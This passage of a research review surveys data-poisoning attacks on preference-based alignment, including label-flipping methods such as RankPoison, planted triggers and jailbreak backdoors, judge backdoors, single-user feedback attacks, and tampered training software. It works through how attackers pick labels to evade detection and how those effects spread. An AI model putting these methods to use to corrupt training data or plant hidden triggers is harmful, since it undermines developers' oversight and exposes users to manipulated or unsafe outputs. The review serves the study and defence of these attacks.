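$$N>\frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\left(2(d+1)\ln\frac{12}{\varepsilon}+\ln\frac{4}{\gamma}\right)$$

where d is the dimension of the class of reward models, ε the permitted loss of success and γ the chance that the guarantee fails. With 20 features, a loss of ten percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, N comes to about 1.3 million. The Amazon comparisons contain at most 9,000 outputs, so the theorem supports the method in principle but says little about experiments of this size.

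Wu and colleagues also trained chatbot policies against reward models poisoned to favor a randomly chosen target answer. A policy trained without poisoning gave that answer less than 1% of the time. The rate rose to 93% with 1% of the labels flipped, 93.5% with 3% flipped, and 99% with 5% flipped.

### Linear and neural reward models on the same data

Wu and colleagues trained both a linear and a neural reward model on the same comparisons only in the Amazon test. To reach 100% success, the attacker had to flip 5% of the labels (225) for the neural model and 10% (450) for the linear one. Each model faced the attack that worked best against it, which makes the test fairer than one that uses a single attack.

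On honest data, the neural network and the linear model were almost equally accurate, predicting 92.3% and 91.5% of held-out comparisons correctly. On the training comparisons, the neural network reached 100% and the linear model 92.3%. This difference in fit probably explains much of the difference in robustness. Because the network can fit every label, including false ones, it can raise the scores of outputs close to the target while leaving the rest roughly unchanged. A linear model can only raise the target's score by changing weights that also determine thousands of other scores, and the honest labels on those outputs counteract the change.

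This does not conflict with the theorem about extra features in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, because that theorem applies to attacks on a complete reward function, not to the promotion of one output. The experiment covers only one dataset and two small models, so it does not show that linear reward models are generally twice as robust. No comparable test appears to exist for a large language model with only its last layer retrained.

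### Flipping labels to make answers longer

Wang and colleagues attacked a tendency instead of a single answer. Their method, RankPoison, selects labels from PKU-SafeRLHF in three steps:

1. It keeps the comparisons in which annotators preferred the shorter answer, since only these can teach the reward model to favour length when flipped.
2. It calculates the gap between the two answers' scores under an honest reward model and keeps the comparisons with the smallest gaps, up to 25% of the dataset. This is the quality filter.
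3. From those, it flips the comparisons with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

Flipping a label adds exactly the score gap to the training loss, so the filter selects the flips that conflict least with what the model learned from honest annotators. In the linear model, the second and third steps select pairs that differ greatly in length but little in safety. Flipping these pairs changes the weight for length substantially but barely changes the weights that matter for safety.

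The table compares the result with an honest baseline and with 5% of flips chosen at random from the comparisons that passed the first step. Harmful answers are those that a separate classifier flagged.

| | Honest labels | Random choice | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pairs where the longer answer scores higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 63 | 74 | 86 |
| Answers longer than the baseline's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
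| Reward model's accuracy on safety labels | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

Poisoning only removed the reward model's slight penalty on longer answers, yet the policy's answers grew by 36%. A check of the reward model alone would have underestimated the effect on the policy. Without the attacker's filter, 82% of answers were longer than the baseline's, but 16.7% were harmful, which a developer would be more likely to notice. The attacker can apply the filter without an unpoisoned reward model, because a public classifier of harmful answers worked equally well.

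With 1% of labels flipped, RankPoison failed, as fewer than half of the policy's answers were longer than the baseline's. Wang and colleagues put the minimum for a successful attack at 3%. Making a reward model favour length takes more flips than promoting a single answer because nearly every comparison pairs a longer answer with a shorter one, so most of the dataset affects the weight on length. The full PKU-SafeRLHF set has about 330,000 entries, so 5% is about 16,500 labels, compared with the 90 or so that were enough to promote one answer in the smaller version. Flipping that many is more feasible than it sounds because only 70 annotators labelled the full set. Above 5%, the attack weakened because it was using most of the pairs that passed the filter.

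The method also worked for exclamation marks. Flipping 5% of the preference labels to favour them raised the share of the policy's answers containing exclamation marks from 1.7% to 76%.

In another version, Wang and colleagues flipped labels only for questions that contained the trigger word "How". The poisoned policy wrote a longer answer than the baseline for 70.15% of questions that began with "How" and 54.37% of other questions. Average length rose by 24% with the trigger and by 14% without it, so the attack also affected the kinds of questions whose labels had not been flipped.

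The reward model was much more selective than the policy. It preferred the longer answer in 65% of test pairs for questions with the trigger, up from 33%, but stayed at about 44% for other questions. Most of the leakage therefore seems to have arisen when the policy was learning from the scores. The policy answers every question with the same parameters, so a habit rewarded on "How" questions can carry over to the rest. The attack was also less well hidden than the overall figures suggest, because the reward model's accuracy on safety labels for "How" questions fell from 71% to 60%.

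### Larger and newer models

Wang and colleagues repeated the length attack on LLaMA-13B, which is nearly twice the size of their main model. They found that 73.7% of answers were longer than the baseline's, almost the same as in the original experiment, but the average increase in length was 24% instead of 36%. On OPT-6.7B, an older model, only 50.2% of answers were longer. That model also learned safety poorly from unaltered labels, so it may have learned little from the reward model in general.

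The DPO version of the length attack in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* is the closest thing to a recent replication. With the original 5% of flips, the attack lengthened Llama-2-13b's responses slightly less than Llama-2-7b's on PKU-SafeRLHF but more on HH-RLHF. The HH-RLHF difference could be chance, since the standard errors are 36 percentage points for the smaller model and 55 for the larger. The dataset mattered far more than model size, with Llama-2-13b's increase over six times as large on HH-RLHF as on PKU-SafeRLHF.

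In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped some of the labels in a set of about 102,000 safety comparisons used to train two newer reward models, built on Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Their attacker wants the reward model to misjudge safety in general without becoming worse at ordinary conversation. They chose which labels to flip using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the reward model's internal activity down into thousands of separate features. They identified 32 features related to safety, such as one that responds to harmful or discriminatory content, and flipped the comparisons in which these features most strongly favoured the preferred response. As baselines, they flipped labels at random or according to the score gap given by the model trained on unflipped labels, presumably starting with the largest gaps.

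The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of test comparisons.

| Model and choice of flips | Safety, 0.5% flipped | Safety, 5% flipped | Chat, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, random | 93.2% | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| 1B, score gap | 89.9% | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| 1B, safety features | 83.1% | 71.8% | 91.3% |
| 3B, random | 94.7% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| 3B, score gap | 93.2% | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| 3B, safety features | 86.9% | 75.1% | 90.5% |

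With no labels flipped, the smaller model scored 92.3% on safety and the larger 94.9%, and both scored about 89% on chat. Flipping a well-chosen 0.5% of the labels, or about 510, lowered safety accuracy by nine points in the smaller model and eight in the larger. Flipping ten times as many lowered it by about 20 points in both. Tripling the size of the model therefore made almost no difference to the damage, and the first few hundred flips did far more harm per label than later ones.

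In the other rows, the effect depends heavily on which labels are flipped. Random flips left safety scores almost unchanged, though chat accuracy fell by about five points. Flipping pairs with large score gaps reduced chat accuracy to little better than chance, which any routine test would reveal. RankPoison's quality filter instead selects pairs with small gaps. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a cruder way to limit an attack to one subject, in which the attacker finds the comparisons on a chosen topic and reverses some or all of their labels. The reward model then misjudges answers on that topic.

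Random errors can be far more numerous and still do little harm. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment with reward models of several sizes in which 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from those that noise-free comparisons would have produced. The scaling trend that the paper derives from theory still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. The errors came from the Bradley-Terry model, which concentrates them on pairs of outputs with similar scores, where they matter least. Pairs whose scores differ by 0.1 are mislabeled about 48% of the time, compared with about 12% for pairs whose scores differ by 2. Fitting a reward model under the same assumption accounts for errors in this pattern.

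None of the later experiments repeats the single-answer attack on a newer reward model, so the 0.3% figure has not been directly replicated. For broader attacks, model size has had no consistent effect between 1 and 13 billion parameters. Developers now build much larger reward models. The conventional reward model in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, starts from a 70-billion-parameter language model.

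### Reward models that write out their reasoning

Some recent reward models, called generative reward models, write a critique of an answer before they score it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* built one from a 49-billion-parameter model that already reasoned before responding, after an attempt with an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model failed. Developers can read the critique as well as the score, which might make false labels easier to spot.

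Even with the critique, training still depends on the labels. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) trains a reasoning reward model on ordinary preference data with the usual Bradley-Terry likelihood, averaged over the lines of reasoning the model might write. Part of each training step makes a line of reasoning more likely according to how strongly it supports the recorded preference.

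Suppose the model is equally likely to write either of two critiques. After writing the first, it prefers answer A with 90% probability, and after the second, with 40%. If the label favours A, the first critique receives 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 69%, of the credit. If an attacker flips the label to B, the second receives 0.6/(0.1 + 0.6), or 86%. In this set-up, a false label would teach the model to argue for the wrong answer as well as score it highly, and a developer who read the critique would find that it matched the score.

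The nearest experimental evidence concerns judges, language models that grade other models' answers. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B as a judge that writes feedback and then gives a mark from 1 to 5. They inserted a trigger, such as the rare word "cf", into some of the training answers and changed the marks for those answers to 5. They also trained the attacker's chatbot to include the trigger in everything it wrote. Poisoning 1% of the judge's training data tripled the chatbot's mark. With 10% poisoned and full control over which examples to alter, the average mark rose from 1.5 to 4.9.

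The damage depended heavily on the attacker's access. An attacker who could plant the trigger in good answers, but could not change any marks or choose which examples the developer used, raised the mark by only about 20%. All of these attackers could edit the text of the answers, which gives the judge a distinctive feature to associate with high marks. An annotator who can only flip labels must rely on features already in the answers, and Tong and colleagues did not test that case. Their results make it unlikely that written feedback alone protects a model, but they do not show how many flipped labels a reasoning reward model can tolerate.

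## Experiments that follow poisoned comparisons into the trained policy

A false score does harm only if the policy learns from it. Policy training sometimes magnifies the damage. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the reward model lost only a slight bias against long answers, yet the policy's answers became 36% longer. In other experiments, the policy behaved normally even though the reward model was badly corrupted. The effect on the policy depends largely on whether it ever produces the answers that the false labels favour, because reinforcement learning can only reward answers the policy generates.

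### Promoting a name

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a language model mention a chosen company or group, either favourably or unfavourably. They tested 24 attacks, one for each combination of six targets (including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees), two tones and two datasets. Their attacker adds comparisons to a public dataset but does not control how the developer uses it.

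Baumgärtner and colleagues used a language model to rewrite answers that annotators had preferred so that they mentioned the target in the desired tone. Most of the injected comparisons ranked a rewritten answer above one that annotators had rejected. The rest trained the reward model to distinguish tone, by ranking an answer that mentioned the target in the wrong tone below either a rewritten answer or a rejected one. The researchers added 3,500 comparisons (1% of the original data) to the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which is based on Reddit votes, and 2,000 (4.6%) to the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They also put rewritten answers into the examples used to fine-tune the policy before any reward model was involved, at rates of 5.1% for SHP and 2.3% for HH-RLHF.

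The table shows how often the reward model scored a rewritten answer above the preferred answer it was based on. The training data contained no comparisons of this kind.

| Dataset and tone | Unpoisoned reward model | Poisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, favourable | 30.5% | 95.2% |
| HH-RLHF, unfavourable | 13.9% | 80.4% |
| SHP, favourable | 62.1% | 91.2% |
| SHP, unfavourable | 67.4% | 88.5% |

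Accuracy on honest comparisons stayed at about 72% on both datasets. On SHP, the unpoisoned model already favoured the rewritten answers, perhaps because they were more polished than Reddit comments, so the poisoning accounts for only part of the final figures.

Baumgärtner and colleagues trained the policy with best-of-N, a simple method in which the policy writes 32 answers to each prompt and the developer fine-tunes it on the one the reward model scores highest. They ran three rounds and counted an attack as successful if the share of test prompts whose top-ranked answer contained the target in the right tone rose over the rounds and reached at least 10% by the end. By this standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. With a favourable tone, all six targets on HH-RLHF and four of the six on SHP ended up in at least 95% of top-ranked answers, even when the prompt was unrelated. Unfavourable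 mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases they never appeared in more than 3% of top-ranked answers. Because the poisoned reward model chose the answers being counted, the results for early rounds overstate how often a user who receives a single answer would see the target.

Best-of-N can quickly amplify a reward model's preference. If 5.3% of the policy's answers mention the target as the attacker wants, a batch of 32 has about an 82% chance (1 − 0.947³²) of including at least one. A reward model that always preferred those answers would put the target into about 82% of the next round's training examples. If only one answer in 1,000 mentioned the target this way, the figure would be about 3%.

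In the experiment, every attack succeeded if the policy mentioned the target more than 5.3% of the time before the first round. The reward model also had to prefer the rewritten answers at least 82.8% of the time, with one exception. The rate probably has to be this high because the winning answer must outscore 31 others, not just one.

Baumgärtner and colleagues also had an unpoisoned reward model choose among the poisoned policy's answers. After fine-tuning and after the first round, it seldom picked answers containing the target, although some were available. It picked them more often only when most of the answers contained the target. The poisoned fine-tuning data therefore seems to have introduced the first mentions, and the poisoned reward model seems to have made them more frequent. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that an attacker who can poison only the reward model's data would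 probably fail with a name that the policy rarely uses. This can't be a general rule, since Wu and colleagues' policies learned to give a target answer that an unpoisoned policy gave less than 1% of the time.

### When the policy resists a corrupted reward model

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied dishonest annotators who want to plant a hidden trigger that makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 0.5% of the safety comparisons, or about 212, reduced the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from about 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. The policy, trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, remained safe until about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. This tenfold gap was similar for policies with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

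At the lower poisoning rate, the reward model's accuracy of 44% was close to chance, so its rankings were closer to random than reversed. At the 5% rate, its accuracy was below 30% and it scored harmful answers higher by wider margins. Margins matter because, when training penalizes departures from the reference policy with weight β, a lead of g points multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by e^(g/β). If the reference policy gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time and β is 0.1, a lead of 0.2 raises that rate to only 0.7%, while a lead of 0.7 raises it to about 52%. Reward models with these leads would both fail an accuracy test, but only the one with the larger lead would produce a visibly harmful policy.

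The policy also needs opportunities to learn the behaviour. Annotators do not write or label answers during policy training, so the policy has to produce a harmful answer to a prompt containing the trigger before the reward model can reinforce it. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer would reuse the annotators' prompts at this stage, so a lower poisoning rate also gave the policy fewer opportunities to learn. At 0.5%, only one prompt in 200 contained the trigger. A developer who used fresh prompts would presumably give the attacker even fewer chances.

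Another explanation from Rando and Tramèr is that RLHF already copes with a great deal of disagreement among annotators. This fits the results less well, because disagreement enters through the data for the reward model, which a few false labels were able to corrupt. The 5% threshold is not fixed, since an attack limited to one harmful subject worked at 3%, though it carried over poorly to other subjects.

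### Direct preference optimisation

DPO trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, so there is no separate reward model to absorb some of the damage. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, attacked it using the same safety data as Rando and Tramèr and a similar trigger. They either chose the comparisons to poison at random or selected those on which a policy trained on honest data had the largest gap in implicit reward. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the poisoned policy's answers to 200 test prompts from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data:

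| Comparisons poisoned | Random choice | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning a selected 0.5% of the comparisons did as much harm as poisoning 4% at random. Because PPO required 4% or more, Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that DPO is much more vulnerable.

The contrast between DPO and PPO is weaker than it looks. With random selection, DPO needed about 4%, only slightly less than PPO. The number of training passes also matters. After two passes, the selected 0.5% had raised the rating only to 2.09, compared with 1.99 for a random 0.5%. The PPO figures come from Rando and Tramèr, who ran PPO for a single pass in most of their experiments, so the two methods were not compared under the same training conditions.

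Carefully selecting which comparisons to poison helped the attack on DPO but not the attack on PPO, and this is the stronger evidence for a difference between the two. In the PPO attack, Rando and Tramèr also tried poisoning the comparisons with the largest score gaps, which worked no better than choosing at random.

The DPO loss explains why these comparisons are useful to an attacker. Each comparison's gradient is weighted by σ(r̂_l − r̂_w), where r̂_w and r̂_l are the implicit rewards of the answers labelled as preferred and rejected. If a policy trained on honest data scores the preferred answer 3 higher than the rejected one, the honest label has a weight of σ(−3), or 0.05. Flipping the label raises the weight to σ(3), or 0.95. The false label therefore has about 20 times the weight of the honest one until training narrows the gap between the two rewards.

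A reward model's loss contains the same weights as DPO's, so the difference between the two methods probably arises later. Under DPO, a false label directly raises the probability of the answer the attacker favours, even if the policy would never have generated it. With a separate reward model, the false label changes only the scores. It affects the policy only if the policy generates a similar answer and the reward model also scores that answer highly.

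In theory this buffer should not exist. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same objective as ordinary policy training, and the two methods have the same best policy if reward modelling and policy training are both exact. In practice, reinforcement learning samples a limited number of answers and may never find those that a corrupted reward model scores highest. This may be why the experiments seem to contradict the theoretical result of Nika and colleagues that DPO is more resistant for targets far from the reference policy. They analysed the best policy for a given reward, not the one that a short training run reaches. The buffer is an unreliable defence, because a developer who trains for longer or samples more answers to get better results gives the policy more chances to find the bad answers.

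To select the most useful comparisons, the attacker needs a policy trained on honest data, and the selection differs from model to model. Among the top 0.5%, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B had 22% in common, while Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2025), a longer preprint of the study, Pathmanathan and colleagues also report results for Mistral 7B. They based the harm score on an unpoisoned reward model's scores. Poisoning a selected 0.5% of the comparisons raised the harm score to only 1.6 after five passes, while poisoning a selected 1% raised it to 4.6. Whether 0.5% is enough therefore depends on the model as well as on which comparisons are chosen.

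The preprint describes attacks with triggers as less practical, because they require annotators who can change the prompts. When the attacker could only flip labels, flipping them on a selected 25% of the data did about as much harm as flipping 50% at random. The linear theory helps explain the difference between the two kinds of attack. Honest comparisons about safety counteract every label that favours a harmful answer, but no honest comparison contains the trigger, so nothing in the data directly counteracts what the model learns about it.

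In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, Baumann (2024) applied Rando and Tramèr's attack to DPO and three related methods and questioned how robust those methods are. Fu and colleagues found only modest differences among five methods that train directly on comparisons. In attacks meant to make Llama-2-7b less helpful or less harmless, average success ranged from 23 to 30 points.

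The choice of language model mattered far more. Fu and colleagues used DPO to train 22 models on HH-RLHF with 3% of the comparisons poisoned to promote a name or political topic. Attack success, averaged over four targets, ranged from less than one percentage point for Yi-1.5-9b to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models were not consistently more or less vulnerable. Attack success was 67 for Llama-2-7b and 12 for Llama-2-13b, but it rose from 31 for Qwen-2.5-7b to 78 for Qwen-2.5-14b. A poisoning rate that is harmless for one model can therefore be highly effective on another. This is another reason not to attribute the whole gap between 0.5% and 5% to the absence of a reward model.

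### An attacker who runs the training software

Many developers train their models with software that others wrote, such as TRL, an open-source library that had over 8 million downloads by early 2025. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* considers an attacker who builds or tampers with such software. When a user submits preference data, a classifier hidden in the software checks whether the data concerns a subject of interest to the attacker. If it does, the software flips some or all of the relevant labels before training the reward model. Otherwise, the software behaves normally.

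This attacker does not need to recruit annotators or stay within a small budget. The user's copy of the data remains clean, so inspecting the labels before uploading them would not reveal the attack. With this much control, the attacker could also replace the reward model or change the training objective.

The paper tested the attack on a user who wants to reduce hate speech. The dataset had 6,192 comparisons, a quarter of which contained hate speech, and the reward models were two small networks. When 25% of the hate speech comparisons had their labels flipped, or about 6% of the whole dataset, accuracy on the general test set fell from 65.7% to 63.7% for one network and from 66.7% to 65.6% for the other. When all of them were flipped, accuracy was still 59% and 63%, so a user who looked only at overall accuracy might blame the low accuracy on a difficult dataset.

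The paper then used PPO to train GPT-2 policies with 117 to 762 million parameters. An unpoisoned reward model gave their answers a different spread of scores even when the software had flipped only a quarter of the relevant labels. With all of them flipped, the scores generally moved towards the undesirable end, but the pattern varied between models, and the largest policy simply seemed to write worse answers. Results were similar with either of the two networks as the reward model. The only evidence is shifts in these small models' scores, without human ratings. It shows that damage from compromised software can reach the policy, but gives little indication of how many flips a larger model would withstand.

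### Share or number of poisoned comparisons

All of these experiments measure the attacker's budget as a percentage of the data. This is a good measure if honest comparisons dilute false ones. But if a fixed number of false comparisons is enough regardless of the dataset's size, percentages make attacks on large datasets look harder than they are. Five percent of one million comparisons is 50,000, which would take many accounts or annotators, whereas a single annotator could supply 250.

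Rando and Tramèr suggest that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. When they poisoned 3% of the data and ran PPO over it twice, training included about 2,550 poisoned prompts, counting repeats. With 5% and one pass, it included about 2,130, but the attack was stronger. This doesn't settle the question, because only the first run repeated prompts, the second used a more thoroughly corrupted reward model, and the size of the dataset never changed.

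Fu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the target's frequency rose roughly in a straight line with the rate. For mentions of Tesla by Qwen-1.5-14b, the fit was

$$\log f = 154\,r - 7.36$$

where f is the frequency and r the poisoning rate. They take this as evidence that even minimal poisoning can have a large effect, but their formula implies the opposite for small rates. Poisoning 0.1% of the data would raise the frequency only from 0.064% to 0.074%. At 5% the formula gives a frequency of 140%, so it must break down somewhere below that. It also cannot separate share from number, because both rise together in a dataset of fixed size.

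The case that poisoning depends on the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, comes from other stages of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a trigger that made them produce gibberish. The larger models were trained on up to 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but 250 poisoned documents were enough for every model, and 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

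They found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers instead of comparisons. The trigger here made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed, and GPT-3.5-turbo behaved similarly.

Souly and colleagues did not test preference data. They note that earlier studies of attacks after pretraining, including those by Rando and Tramèr and by Fu and colleagues, had not examined how success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data. Since then, no published experiment appears to have held the number of false comparisons fixed while varying the number of honest ones, for either a reward model or DPO.

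Their fine-tuning result may not carry over directly. The clean data included ordinary requests and harmful requests that the model refused, but the number of refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples. Only the ordinary requests increased to 100,000, and those do little to counteract what the model learns about harmful requests from the poisoned examples. A developer who collects more safety comparisons adds clean data about harmful requests. That data might still fail to weaken the trigger, since none of it contains the trigger, but the experiment did not test this.

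The linear reward model suggests that the right measure, the number of flipped comparisons or their share of the dataset, depends on the attack. Overturning a general preference for longer answers takes more flips as the dataset grows, so the share matters. For the drug that appears in only five comparisons, one flip is enough however many unrelated comparisons the developer adds. The number therefore matters for attacks on triggers and rare names, as it does for the drug, and the share matters for attacks on general harmfulness. With a separate reward model, the share may matter again when the developer trains the policy. If that training runs for a fixed number of steps on prompts drawn from the whole dataset, adding clean prompts makes the trigger appear less often, even if the reward model is just as corrupted as before.

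## Tests of how far a false label spreads

Researchers usually judge a poisoning attack by whether it reached its target and whether accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed about the same. Neither result shows how the false labels changed the model's scores on other inputs. To measure that, researchers need to compare a poisoned model with an unpoisoned one on inputs that resemble the poisoned ones closely, loosely or not at all. The few tests that have done part of this suggest that false labels can affect prompts whose wording never appeared in the poisoned data, though the effect usually weakens as inputs become less similar to the poisoned ones.

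### Why overall accuracy misses the changes

Accuracy is the share of comparisons on which a reward model agrees with the annotators, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) flipped randomly chosen labels among the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF and trained two kinds of reward model on the result, repeating each run with three or five random seeds. With 10% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but the model's preferred answer changed in 11.3% of the 8,552 test comparisons. These figures imply that about 522 comparisons went from right to wrong and about 445 from wrong to right, and accuracy reflects only the difference of 77. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between training runs, which comparing unpoisoned models with one another would reveal.

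Accuracy also doesn't measure the margin, which is the gap between the two answers' scores. Flipping about 16% of the labels halved the average margin in the smaller model (86 million parameters), and flipping about 33% halved it in a model with 2 billion. Further false labels can reverse a comparison more easily when its margin is smaller.

The flipped labels in this experiment were chosen at random, but they strengthened the correlation between an answer's score and its length, from 0.16 with no labels flipped to 0.22 with 10% flipped and 0.29 with 30% flipped. Random errors can therefore change how a reward model scores inputs unrelated to the mislabelled ones.

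A narrow attack, such as the roughly 90 label flips that promoted a single chatbot answer, is even harder to see in an overall average.

### Four distances from a false label

Suppose an attacker flips a label on the prompt "What should I take for a headache?" so that it favours an answer recommending a certain brand of painkiller. The nearest test uses the same prompt with new pairs of answers. The next uses a paraphrase, such as "How do I get rid of a headache?", and the one after that uses another question on the same topic, such as one about back pain. The furthest test uses an unrelated prompt, such as a request for a soup recipe.

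A nearest-neighbour store would show a limited change at the first two distances and normally none at the last. In a reward model, the change could decline smoothly with distance or persist wherever an answer mentions the brand. The influence formula for linear models suggests that it would persist if brand mentions have their own weight.

Testing whether a false label spreads to paraphrases requires an unpoisoned model for comparison. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes an automated search for rewordings that keep a text's meaning but reverse a reward model's preference. The search was run on ordinary public reward models and a deliberately poisoned one. Reversals are therefore evidence of poisoning only if they are more frequent than in an unpoisoned model.

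### Feedback from a single user

*LLM Hypnosis* tests whether one user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down can change what a chatbot tells everyone else. The attacker cannot write the chatbot's answers, so they prompt it to produce a false one. A typical prompt tells the chatbot to flip a coin and reply with one of two supplied sentences, the first describing a "wag" as an animal from the African jungle and the second as a dog-walking app. The attacker gives a thumbs-up whenever the chatbot replies with the first sentence.

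The coin makes each attempt more productive. If the chatbot writes the false sentence with probability p, the attacker can upvote it in a fraction p of attempts. Each upvote can raise the sentence's log-odds in proportion to 1 − p, because a sentence that is already certain cannot become more likely. The average gain per attempt is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%.

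The experiments used these votes to train the policy with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns directly from single answers marked good or bad, without a separate reward model. In the controlled setting, the training set had 2,000 examples, of which 10% were poisoned and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Each test question offered a true and a false statement, and the attack succeeded on that question if the trained model gave the false statement a higher probability.

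| False content | Attacker's method | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | Votes on the coin prompt | 5% | 51% |
| Invented animals | Votes on the coin prompt followed by a question about the animal | 5% | 65% |
| Invented animals | Direct insertion of the question and the false answer | 5% | 97% |
| Financial news | Votes | 34% | 80.7% |
| Insecure code | Votes | 0–3% | 53% |

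The code attack taught the model to switch off a check on a website's security certificate. It needed more poisoned data than the other attacks, with 2,000 of 5,000 examples (40%) poisoned. This is well above the "few hundred" that *LLM Hypnosis* mentions as enough to change the code.

The three rows on invented animals are a rough test of how much it matters that the training prompt resembles an ordinary user's question. The false claim is the same in all three. A training prompt that asked for a coin toss changed the answers to 51% of the questions, and success rose to 97% as the prompt became more like an ordinary user's question. The comparison is imperfect because an attacker who inserts examples directly also controls the wording of the answers.

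In the direct-insertion test, the model's score on unrelated questions from a shortened general-knowledge exam fell slightly, from 63.2% to 62.9%. This suggests little general loss of ability, but the exam would not show whether the model had started to describe other unfamiliar words as jungle animals.

The more realistic test used open questions such as "What is a wag?", with no answers to choose from. GPT-4o judged whether the replies contained the false claims or signs of their influence, and an automatic check looked for the insecure setting in code. The code attack still worked 60% of the time. Invented facts and false news usually did not appear, and success was only 16% even when 5,000 of 10,000 training examples were poisoned. In a separate check, the effect was much smaller with DPO than with KTO.

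A two-option test can exaggerate an attack because it measures which sentence is more probable, even if both are very improbable. Suppose a true sentence has a probability of 1 in 2,000, and poisoning raises a false one from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The false sentence is now the more probable of the two, so it is chosen every time in the test, but the chatbot would write it in only one reply in 1,000. The insecure setting may have carried over better because it is one small addition to code that the model would have written anyway. The runs for open questions were also trained differently, with three passes through the data at a fifth of the learning rate, so the question format may not explain the whole gap.

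The false-news experiments also provide evidence on whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters. They varied the amounts of ordinary and poisoned feedback separately, with 240 training runs for each combination. When 1,000 poisoned examples were mixed with 2,000 ordinary ones (a 33% share), success on the two-option test was 85%. With 10,000 ordinary examples (a 9% share), it was 73%, so most of the effect remained. As in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, the ordinary examples were mostly unrelated to the attacker's subject.

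### Triggers that the poisoned data did not contain

Fu and colleagues' test covers more models and attacks than any other test of poisoned preference data described so far. They tried two types of attack on 22 models in eight scenarios. Four scenarios promote a name or political topic, and the other four each lower one quality of the answers (helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty or instruction-following) when the prompt contains a trigger.

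Mentions of Trump rose more steeply with the poisoning rate in some models than in others. According to the fitted curves, each extra percentage point of poisoned data multiplied these mentions by about 1.8 in Phi-2, a small model, and by about 6.2 in Llama-3-8b, although the Llama-3-8b curve fit the data loosely.

Model size had no consistent effect on promotion, but in the attacks on quality, larger models lost more quality on average in all six model families with results for more than one size. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the loss rose from 16 points for the model with 0.5 billion parameters to 33 for the one with 32 billion. This may partly be because better models have more quality to lose. The loss also depended heavily on the quality under attack, ranging from 21 to 58 points for helpfulness but from almost zero to 12 for honesty.

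Without the trigger, quality usually stayed within about two points of an unpoisoned model's, so the poisoning seldom affected ordinary prompts. To test whether the effect extended to triggers absent from the poisoned data, Fu and colleagues added a line stating the current year to every training prompt. The unpoisoned examples had 2022 or 2023, and the poisoned 3% had 2024 or 2025. They then tested the models with other years. The table gives average quality scores from a public reward model.

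| Year in the prompt | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 (poisoned) | 2025 (poisoned) | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Llama-3-8b | 63.0 | 63.2 | 27.5 | 27.2 | 28.2 | 32.1 |
| Helpfulness, Qwen-1.5-14b | 62.7 | 63.1 | 18.8 | 17.9 | 18.7 | 18.7 |
| Truthfulness, Llama-3-8b | 71.3 | 71.1 | 62.5 | 57.7 | 53.5 | 52.5 |

This training did not include 2026 or 2027, yet both models became almost as unhelpful for those years as for the poisoned ones. Llama-3-8b was even less truthful for the later years than for the poisoned ones. The years before 2022 were also absent from the training, but the effect did not spread to them.

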